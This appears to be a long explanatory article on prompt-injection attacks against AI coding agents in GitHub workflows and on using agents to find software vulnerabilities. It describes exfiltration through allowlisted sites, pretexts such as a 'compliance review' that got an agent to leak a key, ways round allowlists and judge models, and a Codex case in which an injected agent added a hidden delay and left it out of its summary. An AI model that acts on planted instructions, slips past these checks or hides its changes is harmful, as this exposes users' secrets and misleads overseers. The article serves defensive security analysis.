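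Meged found three flaws in the version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions, finding a new one each time Anthropic fixed the last. The harness ran 23 checks for dangerous commands, but they treated one option of git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, as harmless text. That option gives the location of a program for git to run, so an attacker could use it to run arbitrary code. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read files.

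The third flaw was in a list of websites that the agent could fetch without asking for permission. The list included all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and download counts are public. An attacker who had inserted text into the agent's context could make it fetch chosen files, encoding a secret in their download counts. According to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an attacker could use this method to leak any file or command output that Claude Code could access. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

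Gemini CLI's harness removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but that process could read them from its parent. Google's advisory of 24 April (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026) covers two related weaknesses. In headless mode, with nobody at the keyboard, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded its settings. If the folder held a stranger's proposed change, those settings could run code. Novee, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), explained that this happened on the host machine before the sandbox started.

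The other weakness affected a mode that approves every tool call. In that mode, the harness did not check which shell commands the operator had allowed, so permission to run one harmless command became permission to run any command. An attacker needed only a workflow that read text from strangers and allowed some shell commands.

Google now requires operators to mark a folder as trusted in headless mode, and the harness enforces the command list. Google warned that these changes would stop some existing workflows from working properly. Operators whose workflows handle text from strangers are supposed to read Google's hardening guide before turning trust on. This protects them only if they follow the guide.

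OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same working folder, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could use the first run to write instructions into AGENTS.md, which the second run loaded as trusted. Splitting an agent's work between a less privileged run and a more privileged one is a sensible way to follow the Rule of Two, but the shared folder recombined the capabilities that the split was meant to separate. OpenAI separated the runs into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar two-stage workflows may still be exposed.

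Like Meged, RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found flaws of this kind. He bypassed a permission check in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which let an attacker take over a vulnerable public repository with a single GitHub issue. Anthropic's repository for the action used the same workflow, so an attacker could have pushed malicious code to every project that relied on the action. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the core flaw within four days. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, adds that attackers were exploiting variants of the misconfigurations he describes before he published.

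Tenable (2026), a security company, found that the same action loaded a configuration file from a stranger's proposed change and started whatever program the file named. A privileged user first had to trigger the action, for example by commenting. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes another attack through comments, which Aonan Guan confirmed against several vendors' agents.

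Microsoft found that Claude Code could leak an Anthropic key even though the sandbox around its shell tool was sound. Anthropic had isolated that tool and removed secrets from its environment, but the tool that reads files ran outside the sandbox and could still read the key. The testers described the task as a "compliance review" and asked for the key in a slightly altered form. The model complied, and GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't recognise the altered key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May.

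Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most. Security companies rate flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Google's advisory carries a 10.0, and Anthropic gave RyotaK's findings 7.8. GitLab lists the Hugging Face flaw at 6.5 (medium), on the assumption that the victim has to do something for the attack to work. Wiz lists the same flaw at 9.1 (critical) under the same version of CVSS and at 6.0 under a newer one. A team that first fixes everything above 9 would treat the flaw as urgent if it used Wiz's 9.1 score, but would leave it for later if it used GitLab's.

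### A review that runs the attacker's program

The attacks on GitHub workflows mostly affect unattended agents. The AI Now Institute's attack on library reviews targeted agents that a programmer had started on purpose. It required Claude Code to be in Auto mode, or Codex in its equivalent, where a classifier rather than a person approves commands. The attack needed no plugin, MCP server or configuration file.

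The library's documentation recommended a script as the project's usual security check, and the script started a disguised malicious program. Running a project's own security check is a reasonable step in a security review, so the planted text fitted the user's request without ordering the agent to do anything.

The institute developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same attack worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 reported that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 reported that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked directly whether the code contained prompt injections, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found none. The institute writes that the attack succeeded "numerous times", but gives no success rate.

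The institute concludes that no agent should take in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, which would rule out most automated review of open-source code. It argues that sandboxes don't solve the problem because they have flaws too, but its attack didn't try to escape from one. The evidence is strong against reviewing untrusted code on a machine that holds keys, but much weaker against reviewing it on a disposable machine with no keys and no network.

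Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack. The institute told both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it.

### What prompts, allowlists and judge models stop

An approval prompt lets a person stop an action unrelated to the task. If a programmer requests a spelling correction and the agent asks to contact an unknown server, an attentive programmer will refuse. Prompts work best when they are rare enough that an odd request stands out.

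Approval prompts usually aren't rare, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers get used to approving requests without reading them. Praetorian claims that many experienced Claude Code users turn the prompts off altogether, but it gives no figures.

Saving approvals reduces the number of prompts but gives attackers another opening. Suppose a developer lets the agent edit a file that runs whenever a terminal opens. If the harness saves that approval, a later injection can put malicious code in the same file without triggering a prompt. NVIDIA therefore wants a fresh approval for every dangerous action, which by itself would worsen approval fatigue. To compensate, it proposes letting the agent work freely inside the project folder, except on configuration files, and blocking the most sensitive locations outright.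 The developer would then see prompts only for actions that are neither allowed automatically nor blocked.

An allowlist specifies the commands an agent may run and blocks all others. It works well against an agent that tries to use an unrelated program, but badly for development because some of the most ordinary commands run code that somebody else wrote.

If a list permits only the command that runs a project's tests, anyone who can change a test file can still run any code they like without changing the permitted command, because that command executes the project's own code. Installing a package is similar, since many packages run their own code during installation. NVIDIA's testers wrote a malicious package and asked agents to install it. This looks like a standard request, and the testers found that it remained extremely effective.

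A stricter list doesn't help much here. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't monitor or control other programs that the command starts. An approval prompt has the same weakness, because it shows the programmer the command "run the tests" and not the code in the tests. NVIDIA recommends allowing installation only from approved package collections. This blocks a package from an attacker's own address, but not one that an attacker has slipped into a popular collection. Limits that the operating system enforces also cover the programs that a command starts.

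Lists also fail when the harness parses a command differently from the program that runs it, as with the git option in Meged's first attack. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) records a similar flaw, in which combining two everyday commands bypassed Claude Code's limits on writing files. Praetorian found that Claude Code checked only the beginning of a web address against its list of approved sites, so an attacker could register a longer address that started with an approved one. Anthropic fixed that flaw quickly.

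A coding agent can leak data through a website that belongs on its list of allowed sites. In an internal test at the game company Roblox, a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue got Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. Wysopal, in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, notes that the company's monitoring showed a normal process making a normal network request. A developer's agent usually needs GitHub, so few companies could remove it from the list. They could instead restrict which repositories the agent may write to, or keep the credentials away from it.

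The third defence is a second model that judges each request or proposed command. It can stop openly hostile instructions, and it doesn't get tired. But a development tool is useless unless the judge accepts tests and package installations, and attackers hide malicious actions in those commands. A pretext that fools the agent can also fool the judge. NVIDIA recommends recent models as judges because they are harder to manipulate, but its testers expect to subvert nearly all of them given enough time and skill.

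Some attacks bypass the judge. Wysopal describes CoreBreak, a set of flaws in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented it at Black Hat. The software accepted forged tool calls without checking that a model had produced them, and in some cases the model never ran. A judge that reads only the model's input and output would have had nothing to examine.

### Is it a vulnerability if the user trusted the folder?

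When a programmer first opens a project in a coding agent, the harness prompts them to say whether they trust the folder. Many files in the folder, including MCP server definitions and hooks that run at set moments in a session, can start programs. If the programmer clicks yes and a file then runs malicious code, the vendor can say that the programmer agreed to it.

The security company Mindgard tested that reply in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* in February 2026. In its scenario, a programmer trusts a harmless project, and months later an attacker uses an ordinary contribution or a stolen account to change the project's configuration so that it runs a new program. When the programmer downloads the latest version and opens the agent, the agent runs that program without asking again. Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three vendors closed the reports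 without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting what the project adds later, and that code review should catch bad changes. OpenAI added that repeated prompts would tire users. Mindgard answers that the dialog never mentions future changes or contributors, and that reviewers can easily miss one altered word in a large contribution. It also expects few extra prompts, because these files rarely change. Other vendors do ask users again after a change. The code editor Cursor fixed a nearly identical flaw in 2025 within 13 days, and Microsoft's VS Code requires a new confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes.

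The vendors have a better argument than the ones Mindgard reports. Someone who can change a project's configuration can usually also change its tests, which the programmer will eventually run. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an earlier case in which a malicious library rewrote the instructions for Codex, which then added a five-minute delay to a program and didn't mention the delay in its summary. OpenAI planned no change, reasoning similarly that a malicious library can already run code. NVIDIA called that a fair assessment.

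By that reasoning, the test is whether the attacker gains a power they didn't have before. NVIDIA's malicious library gave the attacker little new power. In Meged's attack on Codex, the same instruction file gave the attacker much more, because a run with few privileges wrote it and a run with more privileges followed it.

By this test, code that runs straight after an informed click is not a vulnerability. The situation resembles installing a stranger's program after a clear warning. But the click has to be informed. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code's dialog warned about MCP servers in the project until version 2.1, which dropped the warning. Datadog Security Labs observed that a settings file in a trusted project could make Claude Code run the project's own code before the user had typed anything. A programmer who clicks yes to read a project may not expect that.

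Mindgard's case is a vulnerability, though a fairly modest one. The attacker needs a way to change the project, but can then run code as soon as the agent opens, before the programmer has read the changes or decided to run anything. The programmer did give approval, but for different content. In headless mode, vendors can't argue that the user consented, because nobody clicked to approve anything. Google accepted this when it changed how Gemini CLI grants trust.

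Mindgard proposes recording a digital fingerprint of the files that can start programs, and showing the user what changed whenever the fingerprint no longer matches. Codex already computes such a fingerprint for its project configuration but doesn't use it to withdraw trust. This fix wouldn't stop the AI Now Institute's attack, which worked through ordinary documentation and didn't require the user to click on the trust dialog.

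## Asking a coding agent to think like an attacker

Many people who use coding agents to look for software flaws believe that an agent finds more when it looks at code as an attacker would. Adversarial framing means telling a person or an agent to examine a system from an attacker's point of view. For example, a programmer checking a website's password-reset page could ask the agent how a stranger could use the page to take over someone else's account, rather than just asking it to review the code.

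### Four kinds of adversarial framing

The programmer can present the task as a capture-the-flag contest, telling the agent that it is a competitor and has to find the flaw in the reset page. A real contest always has a flaw to find. So do the training exercises for agents described by AI Engineer, because the designer reproduces at least one flaw before any agent sees the task. Nobody has reproduced a flaw in the reset page, so the agent would be looking for something that may not exist.

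A simpler method is to leave out the contest and tell the agent that a bug exists. The programmer usually doesn't know whether this is true, but can stay honest by asking the agent to assume that the page contains a serious flaw.

Starting from a threat model doesn't require that assumption. For the reset page, the attacker might be anyone who knows a customer's email address and can request a reset but can't read the customer's mail. GitHub's security researchers start their audits of web software this way. One of them, Peter Stöckli, explains in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that their agents first list the software's components, its entry points and the actions users can take, and record what most of these are for. A function that runs commands may be what a library is supposed to offer. It is a vulnerability only if its developers didn't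 intend it, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it.

*Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how searching for vulnerabilities without a threat model can produce false findings. The search turned up a supposed flaw in how a program called htmltree handles PERL5LIB, a setting that tells the Perl language where to look for code. Anyone who can change that setting can already choose which code Perl loads, so the flaw gives an attacker no new abilities.

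Finally, the programmer can give one agent's report to a second agent and ask it to refute the findings. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, explains why he does this in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. Early in a long session, an agent may add a shortcut to the code so that it can log in while debugging. The harness later summarises the session several times, and the note about the shortcut is lost. The agent then finds its own shortcut and reports it as a serious flaw. A separate agent working on a clean copy of the software can see that the flaw isn't there.

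Some teams combine these methods. According to PentesterLab (2026), a training company, the security firm Mandiant has its agents build a threat model, propose ways the software could fail, and then try to confirm or disprove each one before a person reproduces the exploit. Using more agents doesn't guarantee that they will challenge each other's conclusions. PentesterLab also describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents found many flaws that agents working separately had missed, but they agreed too easily and could repeat the same mistake at scale.

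### Where framing becomes a pretext

A pretext is false context meant to make a harmful request look legitimate to an agent. NVIDIA's testers used one when they claimed to be "debugging". Adversarial framing changes how the agent searches, whereas a pretext gives it false information about who is asking or why the request is acceptable.

A prompt that asks a coding agent to think like an attacker can also lie about who is asking. In the comments on *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, one reader objected to a line in a bug-hunting prompt that apparently claimed a connection with Apple's macOS security team. The reader argued that lying has bad consequences, even when it's to a model. Another replied that real attackers will lie, so security research can't rule lying out. That is a good reason for a red team to test whether a model believes false identities, but not a good reason to lie to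 a model that is helping you find bugs.

Contest framing is harder to classify. Carlini said on the podcast that his team tells the model it is in a contest partly so that it doesn't refuse. There was no contest, so the team was using a false statement partly to get past the model's safeguards. But the request was legitimate, because the team was searching open-source code on its own machines and reporting what it confirmed. The same statement would be a pretext if someone used it to attack a company's server.

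An agent that sees only the text can't distinguish these two uses, which is a reason to avoid the fiction when the truth works, as it often does. Carlini simply asked the model to audit the security of the code in a set of content management systems, which people use to run websites. The model found a flaw in one of them, Ghost, that let a stranger create an administrator account.

### The sweep of the Linux kernel

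The best-known use of contest framing is Carlini's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The programme of the *[un]prompted Conference*, a meeting on AI and security, lists his talk on 3 March 2026. Michael Lynch later wrote up the method and results (Lynch, 2026, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*).

According to Lynch, Carlini used a short script that went through the kernel's source code one file at a time, starting Claude Code for each file with permission prompts turned off. In the prompt, Carlini told the agent that it was playing in a capture-the-flag contest, asked it to find a vulnerability, and gave the file's name as a hint. The agent wrote the most serious flaw it found to an output folder.

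An agent tends to do much the same thing every time it receives the same prompt, so naming a different file in the hint gives it a different place to start. Lynch describes this as telling Claude that the bug is probably in that file, but Carlini says the agent doesn't have to read the file and sometimes finds a bug elsewhere. He ran the search perhaps five or ten times on each kernel file he considered interesting and within reach of ordinary programs.

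Carlini thinks he would still beat the model on a self-contained 300-line piece of code, given equal time. But he can't read every file in the kernel, so he has to guess where to look, while the model can read them all, even if half the work goes into drivers nobody has loaded.

The flaw he presented was in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. An attacker needs two client machines:

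1. The first client locks a file and gives the lock an owner name 1,024 bytes long, which is unusual but allowed.
2. The second client asks for the same lock.
3. The server refuses, and prepares a reply that includes the first client's owner name. The reply is 1,056 bytes long.
4. The server writes the reply into a block of memory that holds 112 bytes. The remaining 944 bytes overwrite neighbouring kernel memory, and the attacker chose most of them.

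This is a buffer overflow, but neither client does anything forbidden, and a reviewer who follows only one of them won't see the problem. The original programmer explained in a note that the buffer was 112 bytes because that was enough for the largest operation the server then stored, and added that file locking would come "soon". Lynch dates the change to March 2003, but the record he reproduces is from 22 September 2003, so the flaw was about 22 and a half years old at the time of the talk.

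Carlini told the conference that he now had several remotely exploitable overflows of this kind in the kernel, and said, "I have never found one of these in my life before." Lynch searched the kernel's records and found five vulnerabilities that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini had not reported several hundred more crashes because he hadn't had time to check them and didn't want to send the maintainers "potential slop".

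The sweep shows that a contest prompt can work, but not that the contest framing was responsible for the result, because neither the write-up nor the podcast describes the same search with a neutral prompt. Carlini did try older models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, released roughly eight and six months before Lynch wrote, found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found, which suggests that the model explains much of the result. The file hints probably helped too, since they made the search cover the whole kernel.

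### Does framing help?

The argument for adversarial framing is that models answer the question the user asks, that a neutral request for a review invites general comments about the code, and that a prompt that presupposes a bug makes the model search more deeply. Two controlled studies from 2026 test parts of this argument, but in their prompt comparisons, models give verdicts on pieces of code instead of exploring a project as agents.

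*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code with different wording around it. The main comparison used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and their 435 harmless counterparts. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. The prompts in this second study were neutral, suggested weakly or strongly that the code had a bug, or suggested that it was secure.

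There is good evidence that what a model reports depends on what it is asked to look for. Shahriar and colleagues asked models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. Every model flagged more code when asked for violations. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Rise in vulnerable code flagged | Rise in harmless code flagged |
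|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Reassuring a model about the code can have an even larger effect. When Alexopoulos and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the code was free of a specific type of flaw, it flagged 3.6% of the vulnerable files, down from 97.2% with the neutral prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 percentage points.

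Warnings about the stakes had much less effect. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that missing a flaw could lead to a serious breach, detection was on average the same as with a neutral prompt. When they instead mentioned that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly, detection fell by 25 points. A team would probably gain more by removing a sentence about smooth development from its review prompt than by adding a warning about breaches.

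**A neutral review invites general comments.** Neither study supports this premise, but neither tests it well. With the neutral prompt of Alexopoulos and colleagues, five of the six models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but often for the wrong reason. The stated flaw was unrelated to the real one in 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's correct verdicts and 71% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. However, this prompt still asked about vulnerabilities, while a programmer who types "review this" is asking a much broader question.

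Alexopoulos and colleagues also ran Claude Code with the review prompts of real projects on 17 changes that undid an old security fix under a bland description. It rejected 16 of them. One of the prompts covers clean code and readability as well as security, so a broad request doesn't necessarily make the agent overlook security. But noticing that a short change removes a known fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a large project. The claim that neutral prompts produce bland reviews in open-ended searches rests on practitioners' experience.

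The weakest premise is that presupposing a bug prompts a deeper search. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, asking for violations raised detection by an average of 16 points over a neutral prompt, but it also raised false alarms. Only Llama 3.3 gained more detections than false alarms, by about one point.

Across all the wordings Shahriar and colleagues tested, the detection and false alarm rates moved almost exactly together. A one-point rise in detection came with a 0.99-point rise in false alarms. They compare this to turning a volume knob, because the wording makes a model more likely to call code vulnerable without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

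In one test, attributing code to a senior security engineer made GPT 5.2 more likely to judge it vulnerable. The model changed nine wrong "safe" verdicts to "vulnerable", but identified the real flaw in only two of them. In one of the other cases, an input could crash the program, but the model reported a memory error that didn't exist. The test changed the code's stated author and not the task, but it shows that a verdict can improve without the analysis improving.

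Telling a model that code is vulnerable has mixed results. In one test, Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable. GPT 5.2's detection rate was 9 points lower than with a neutral prompt, and Mistral Small 3's was 6 points lower. In the other study, naming the specific type of flaw changed detection by less than 3 points in five of the six models, because they already flagged nearly everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had flagged less to begin with, detected 15 points more, but its false alarms also rose by almost 14 points. This suggests that the prompt made it more likely to flag code in general.

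One result in that study suggests that models that flag too much may benefit more from scepticism about flaws than from suspicion of the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the code was free of a specific type of flaw, the share of vulnerable files it flagged fell by 22 percentage points, while the share of patched files it flagged fell by 41. Its reasons were also right more often, 58.5% of the time compared with 42.4%. This indirectly supports having a second agent try to refute reports, which also counters the tendency to find fault, though it leads to real flaws being rejected as well.

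The experiments that compared prompts did not let the models search a project. Each model judged only the code it was given, and Shahriar and colleagues limited the explanation to ten words. An agent that assumes there is a bug might open more files, run more tests and discard its first wrong idea, but these experiments could not detect any of that. The newest models in the experiments were also from the generation of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The evidence described here for using contest framing, threat models and agents that try to refute findings in real searches still consists of practitioners' reports.

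### What false alarms cost

Serious bugs are rare, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate can produce a lot of extra work. In an example with invented numbers, a project has 1,000 files, 10 of which contain a serious bug. With a neutral prompt, an agent finds 50% of the bugs and wrongly reports 2% of the clean files. When asked to think like an attacker, it finds 80% of the bugs but wrongly reports 10% of the clean files.

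| Invented example | Neutral prompt | Framed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bugs found, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| False reports, from 990 clean files | about 20 | 99 |
| Reports that someone has to check | about 25 | 107 |
| Share of reports that are real | 20% | about 7% |

With the framed prompt, the agent finds three more bugs but also makes about 79 more false reports, or roughly 26 for each extra bug. If checking a report takes half an hour, the framed prompt adds about 41 hours of work.

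This example assumes that detection rises by 30 points and false alarms by only 8, which is more favorable to framing than Shahriar and colleagues' results. If both rose by 16 points from the same neutral starting point, the framed search would find between one and two more bugs and produce about 158 more false reports.

Test sets with equal numbers of vulnerable and clean files hide this problem. If 500 of the 1,000 files had bugs, the same framed prompt would produce 400 true reports and 50 false ones, so 89% of its reports would be real. The agent is the same, but a buyer who saw only this result would be surprised by the share of false reports on a normal project.

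The false-alarm rates in the studies are also far above 10%. With neutral prompts, five of the six models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested flagged at least 88% of the patched files. A sweep with that rate would report nearly every file in the project. The researchers examined 240 of these alerts by hand and found that a quarter identified real bugs other than the one the patch had fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. The most common mistake in the remaining alerts was overlooking a safety check already in the code.

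A more forceful prompt can't give the model information it lacks. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms from several tools, including Claude Code. One major cause was that a tool had traced the code through only some of the functions involved. If the check that makes an operation safe is in a function the agent hasn't read, telling the agent that a bug exists makes a false report more likely.

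Nobody has published the figures needed to fill in such a table for Carlini's sweep. It produced five confirmed vulnerabilities and several hundred unchecked crashes, but we don't know how many reports were wrong or how many bugs the agent missed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes the same complaint about Mythos, a later Anthropic model. Without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output, outsiders can't tell whether the published successes are typical.

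InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* quotes Lynch's rough estimate that the false-positive rate was below 20% when he used Claude Opus 4.6 for similar searches. He probably means the share of reports that were false, which would be 80% for the neutral prompt in the invented example. That share differs from the false-positive rate in its strict sense, and confusing the two can make a tool look much better or worse than it is. InfoQ gives no counts for the estimate.

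Whether the extra reports are worth it depends on who checks them and how. A company may be willing to read 26 false reports to find one flaw that lets strangers take over its servers, but a volunteer maintainer who receives the same reports unfiltered may stop reading them. When a program can confirm a report automatically, for instance by running an input that should cause a crash, false reports mostly take up computer time, so a setting that produces more reports makes more sense.

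Carlini also limits the pressure to find something, so the agent can look at every file as an attacker would without having to report a bug in each one. For the content management systems, he told the agent that a file might contain no flaw and to write "no findings" in that case. He says a good model gives that answer most of the time.

### When instructions get in the way

Stöckli told Help Net Security that too many instructions can now limit a model's creativity, whereas earlier models needed more prompting for the same task. Stöckli gives no measurements of this effect. GitHub's team still divides an audit into small tasks, but the best way to divide it varies between models. The team tests prompts against each other and drops any added instruction that shows no benefit.

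Carlini's experience suggests the same. His prompt for the content management systems was perhaps 30 lines long, and he had asked Claude to write it. It didn't explain SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, yet the model found a SQL injection flaw in Ghost. Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, predicts in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that people will soon do much important vulnerability research just by pointing an agent at the source code and typing "find me zero days", meaning flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

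Mandiant instead gives its agents rules drawn from its consultants' knowledge of particular languages, frameworks and kinds of flaw. PentesterLab doubts that this is the right long-term approach, because agents can follow many more unusual paths through code than a person can, and a familiar human procedure may limit them. But it likes the stage in which agents propose what could go wrong and then try to disprove it.

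Instructions about the software are easier to justify than instructions about how to think. A model's training may already cover SQL injection, but the fact that a company lets only administrators use a certain page has to come from the code or the prompt. GitHub's researchers sometimes add information from other sources at the threat-modelling stage, and rarely discard what the agent produced there.

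Any comparison of prompts needs to include both clean and vulnerable code. If a team scores its prompts only on files with known bugs, it will tend to keep every alarming instruction, because an agent that reports more files will find more of those bugs even if its judgement hasn't improved.

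## Finding and validating vulnerabilities with coding agents

In the hypothetical search of 1,000 files, an agent asked to think like an attacker found 8 of the 10 serious bugs and made 99 false reports. Suppose a second agent tries to reproduce every report and keeps 95% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. About 8 true reports and 10 false ones remain. A reviewer now has about 18 reports to read instead of 107, and the share that are real rises from 7% to over 40%.

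The check also reduces the number of extra false reports for each extra bug the attacker's prompt finds over the neutral prompt, from about 26 to about 3. With the check, the neutral prompt leaves about 5 true reports and 2 false ones. A team can work with an agent that reports too much if it has a good way to validate reports, which means confirming that a flaw is real, that an attacker can reach it and that it is worth fixing.

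### From source code to a repaired flaw

Teams use different tools but mostly do the work in the same order. Suppose an online shop lets customers view their invoices on a page or download them as PDFs. The page checks that the invoice belongs to the customer, but the download doesn't.

1. **Map the code.** The agent reads the repository and notes its parts: a web server, a customer database and a component that makes PDFs.
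2. **List entry points and intended behaviour.** It lists every address where the server accepts requests, and who should be able to use each. Customers should see their own invoices, and the accountant should see all of them.
3. **Search.** It compares the code behind similar addresses and notices that the download lacks the ownership check.
4. **Reproduce.** It starts a copy of the shop in a sandbox, creates two test customers, logs in as one and requests the other's invoice. If the PDF arrives, the flaw is real.
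5. **Judge severity.** Anyone can open an account, so the attacker needs no special access. If invoices have consecutive numbers, the attacker can download them all.
6. **Report.** A person repeats the test and sends the shop's developers the steps and the consequence.
7. **Help to fix.** Someone proposes the missing check, adds a test that fails without it, and looks for other addresses with the same omission.

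Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 4.6 searched for vulnerabilities by reading a project's past fixes and looking for similar mistakes that nobody had repaired. A fuzzer, the standard automated tool, instead runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began with about 450 lines of instructions that took an agent through a whole audit in one session. As Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains, three agents explore the code in parallel and write a description of it. One agent for each class of attack then tries to break the code, and other agents try to disprove the findings.

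Cloudflare later built a harness around these instructions because a single agent pursues one hypothesis at a time and fills its context window after covering a small part of a large repository. The harness can keep hundreds of investigations separate and resume them later. It can also use one model to find flaws and a different one to check them. In the invented example, a second check with the same rates would cut the 10 remaining false reports to 1, but only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two copies of the same model would probably make the same ones.

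GitHub Security Lab divides its audits into small tasks. It started with authentication and authorisation, the code that decides who can log in and what they may do. Stöckli told Help Net Security that this was partly because he used to build such systems, and partly because models are good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing from one address but present on similar ones. The invoice download flaw is an example. A researcher then decides whether each result is a real bug and whether to report it.

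The security company Quarkslab starts with conventional software. Lair (2026), in *From AI Agents to RCE*, describes a harness that builds a graph of the program, which agents can query to see how functions scattered across many files connect. The work has five stages:

- mapping the program and cutting it into relevant slices
- analysing the slices
- sorting the results and writing proofs of concept
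- chaining flaws together
- building a working exploit

Quarkslab tried this workflow on FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling another computer remotely, and found two vulnerabilities that an attacker could chain to run code on the FreeRDP user's machine.

The two methods differ most in when researchers get involved. GitHub's researchers do most of their checking at the end, while at Quarkslab a researcher checks every step that matters and decides which leads deserve more time. Lair argues that a fully autonomous tool gives the researcher only a conclusion, which they must redo the work to verify. This problem matters most when the target is large and unfamiliar. GitHub's approach seems better suited to auditing many projects for flaws that its researchers already know how to judge.

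Quarkslab also goes further than most maintainers need, because a maintainer can fix a missing check without seeing a complete exploit. But chaining two flaws can show that they are serious together, even if each looks minor alone.

### Why a crash is easier to confirm than a broken rule

A memory error, such as a buffer overflow, often makes the program crash. Developers can make the crash more reliable by building the program with a tool that stops it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. An agent can then write an input, run the program on it, and check whether the program stops. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls a suspected flaw without a working proof "speculation". When Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories, the model wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, ran it, and revised its hypothesis if nothing happened.

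In a search by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The company limited the search to memory errors because they are relatively easy to verify, according to *Bott hittar buggar på löpande band på egen hand*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. The total is therefore weak evidence of how well the model finds other kinds of flaw.

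With the invoice flaw, the server sends the PDF to the wrong customer exactly as it would to the right one, without crashing. The response looks wrong only if you know the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Programmers call a rule that should always hold an *invariant*, and a *logic bug* is a flaw that breaks one. The code often doesn't state its invariants, so an agent has to infer them and may infer one the developers never intended.

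Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a partial solution in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. Their agent infers a rule that a piece of code should obey, for example that saving a file and loading it again returns the same data. Software then tries many inputs to find one that breaks the rule. A failure proves that the code breaks the rule, but the rule itself may be wrong. The researchers tested the agent on 100 popular Python packages and judged 56% of its reports to be valid bugs, and 32% to be bugs they would actually report.

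### Four ways of looking for logic bugs

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, a comparison of four methods, on 2 December 2026. An oracle here is anything a tester can use to determine whether a program has misbehaved, such as a crash for memory errors.

In *agentic code review*, the agent reads the source code, forms hypotheses about what might be wrong, and tests them. In an *informal correctness proof*, the agent tries to argue that a rule always holds in the code, and a step it can't justify may reveal a bug. The other two methods combine a model with an older tool, either a fuzzer or a *symbolic execution* engine, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would make the program take each path.

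Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test that used 21 bugs made public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the PNG library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix and ran every method three times per bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input produced a different result in the repaired version than in the unrepaired one.

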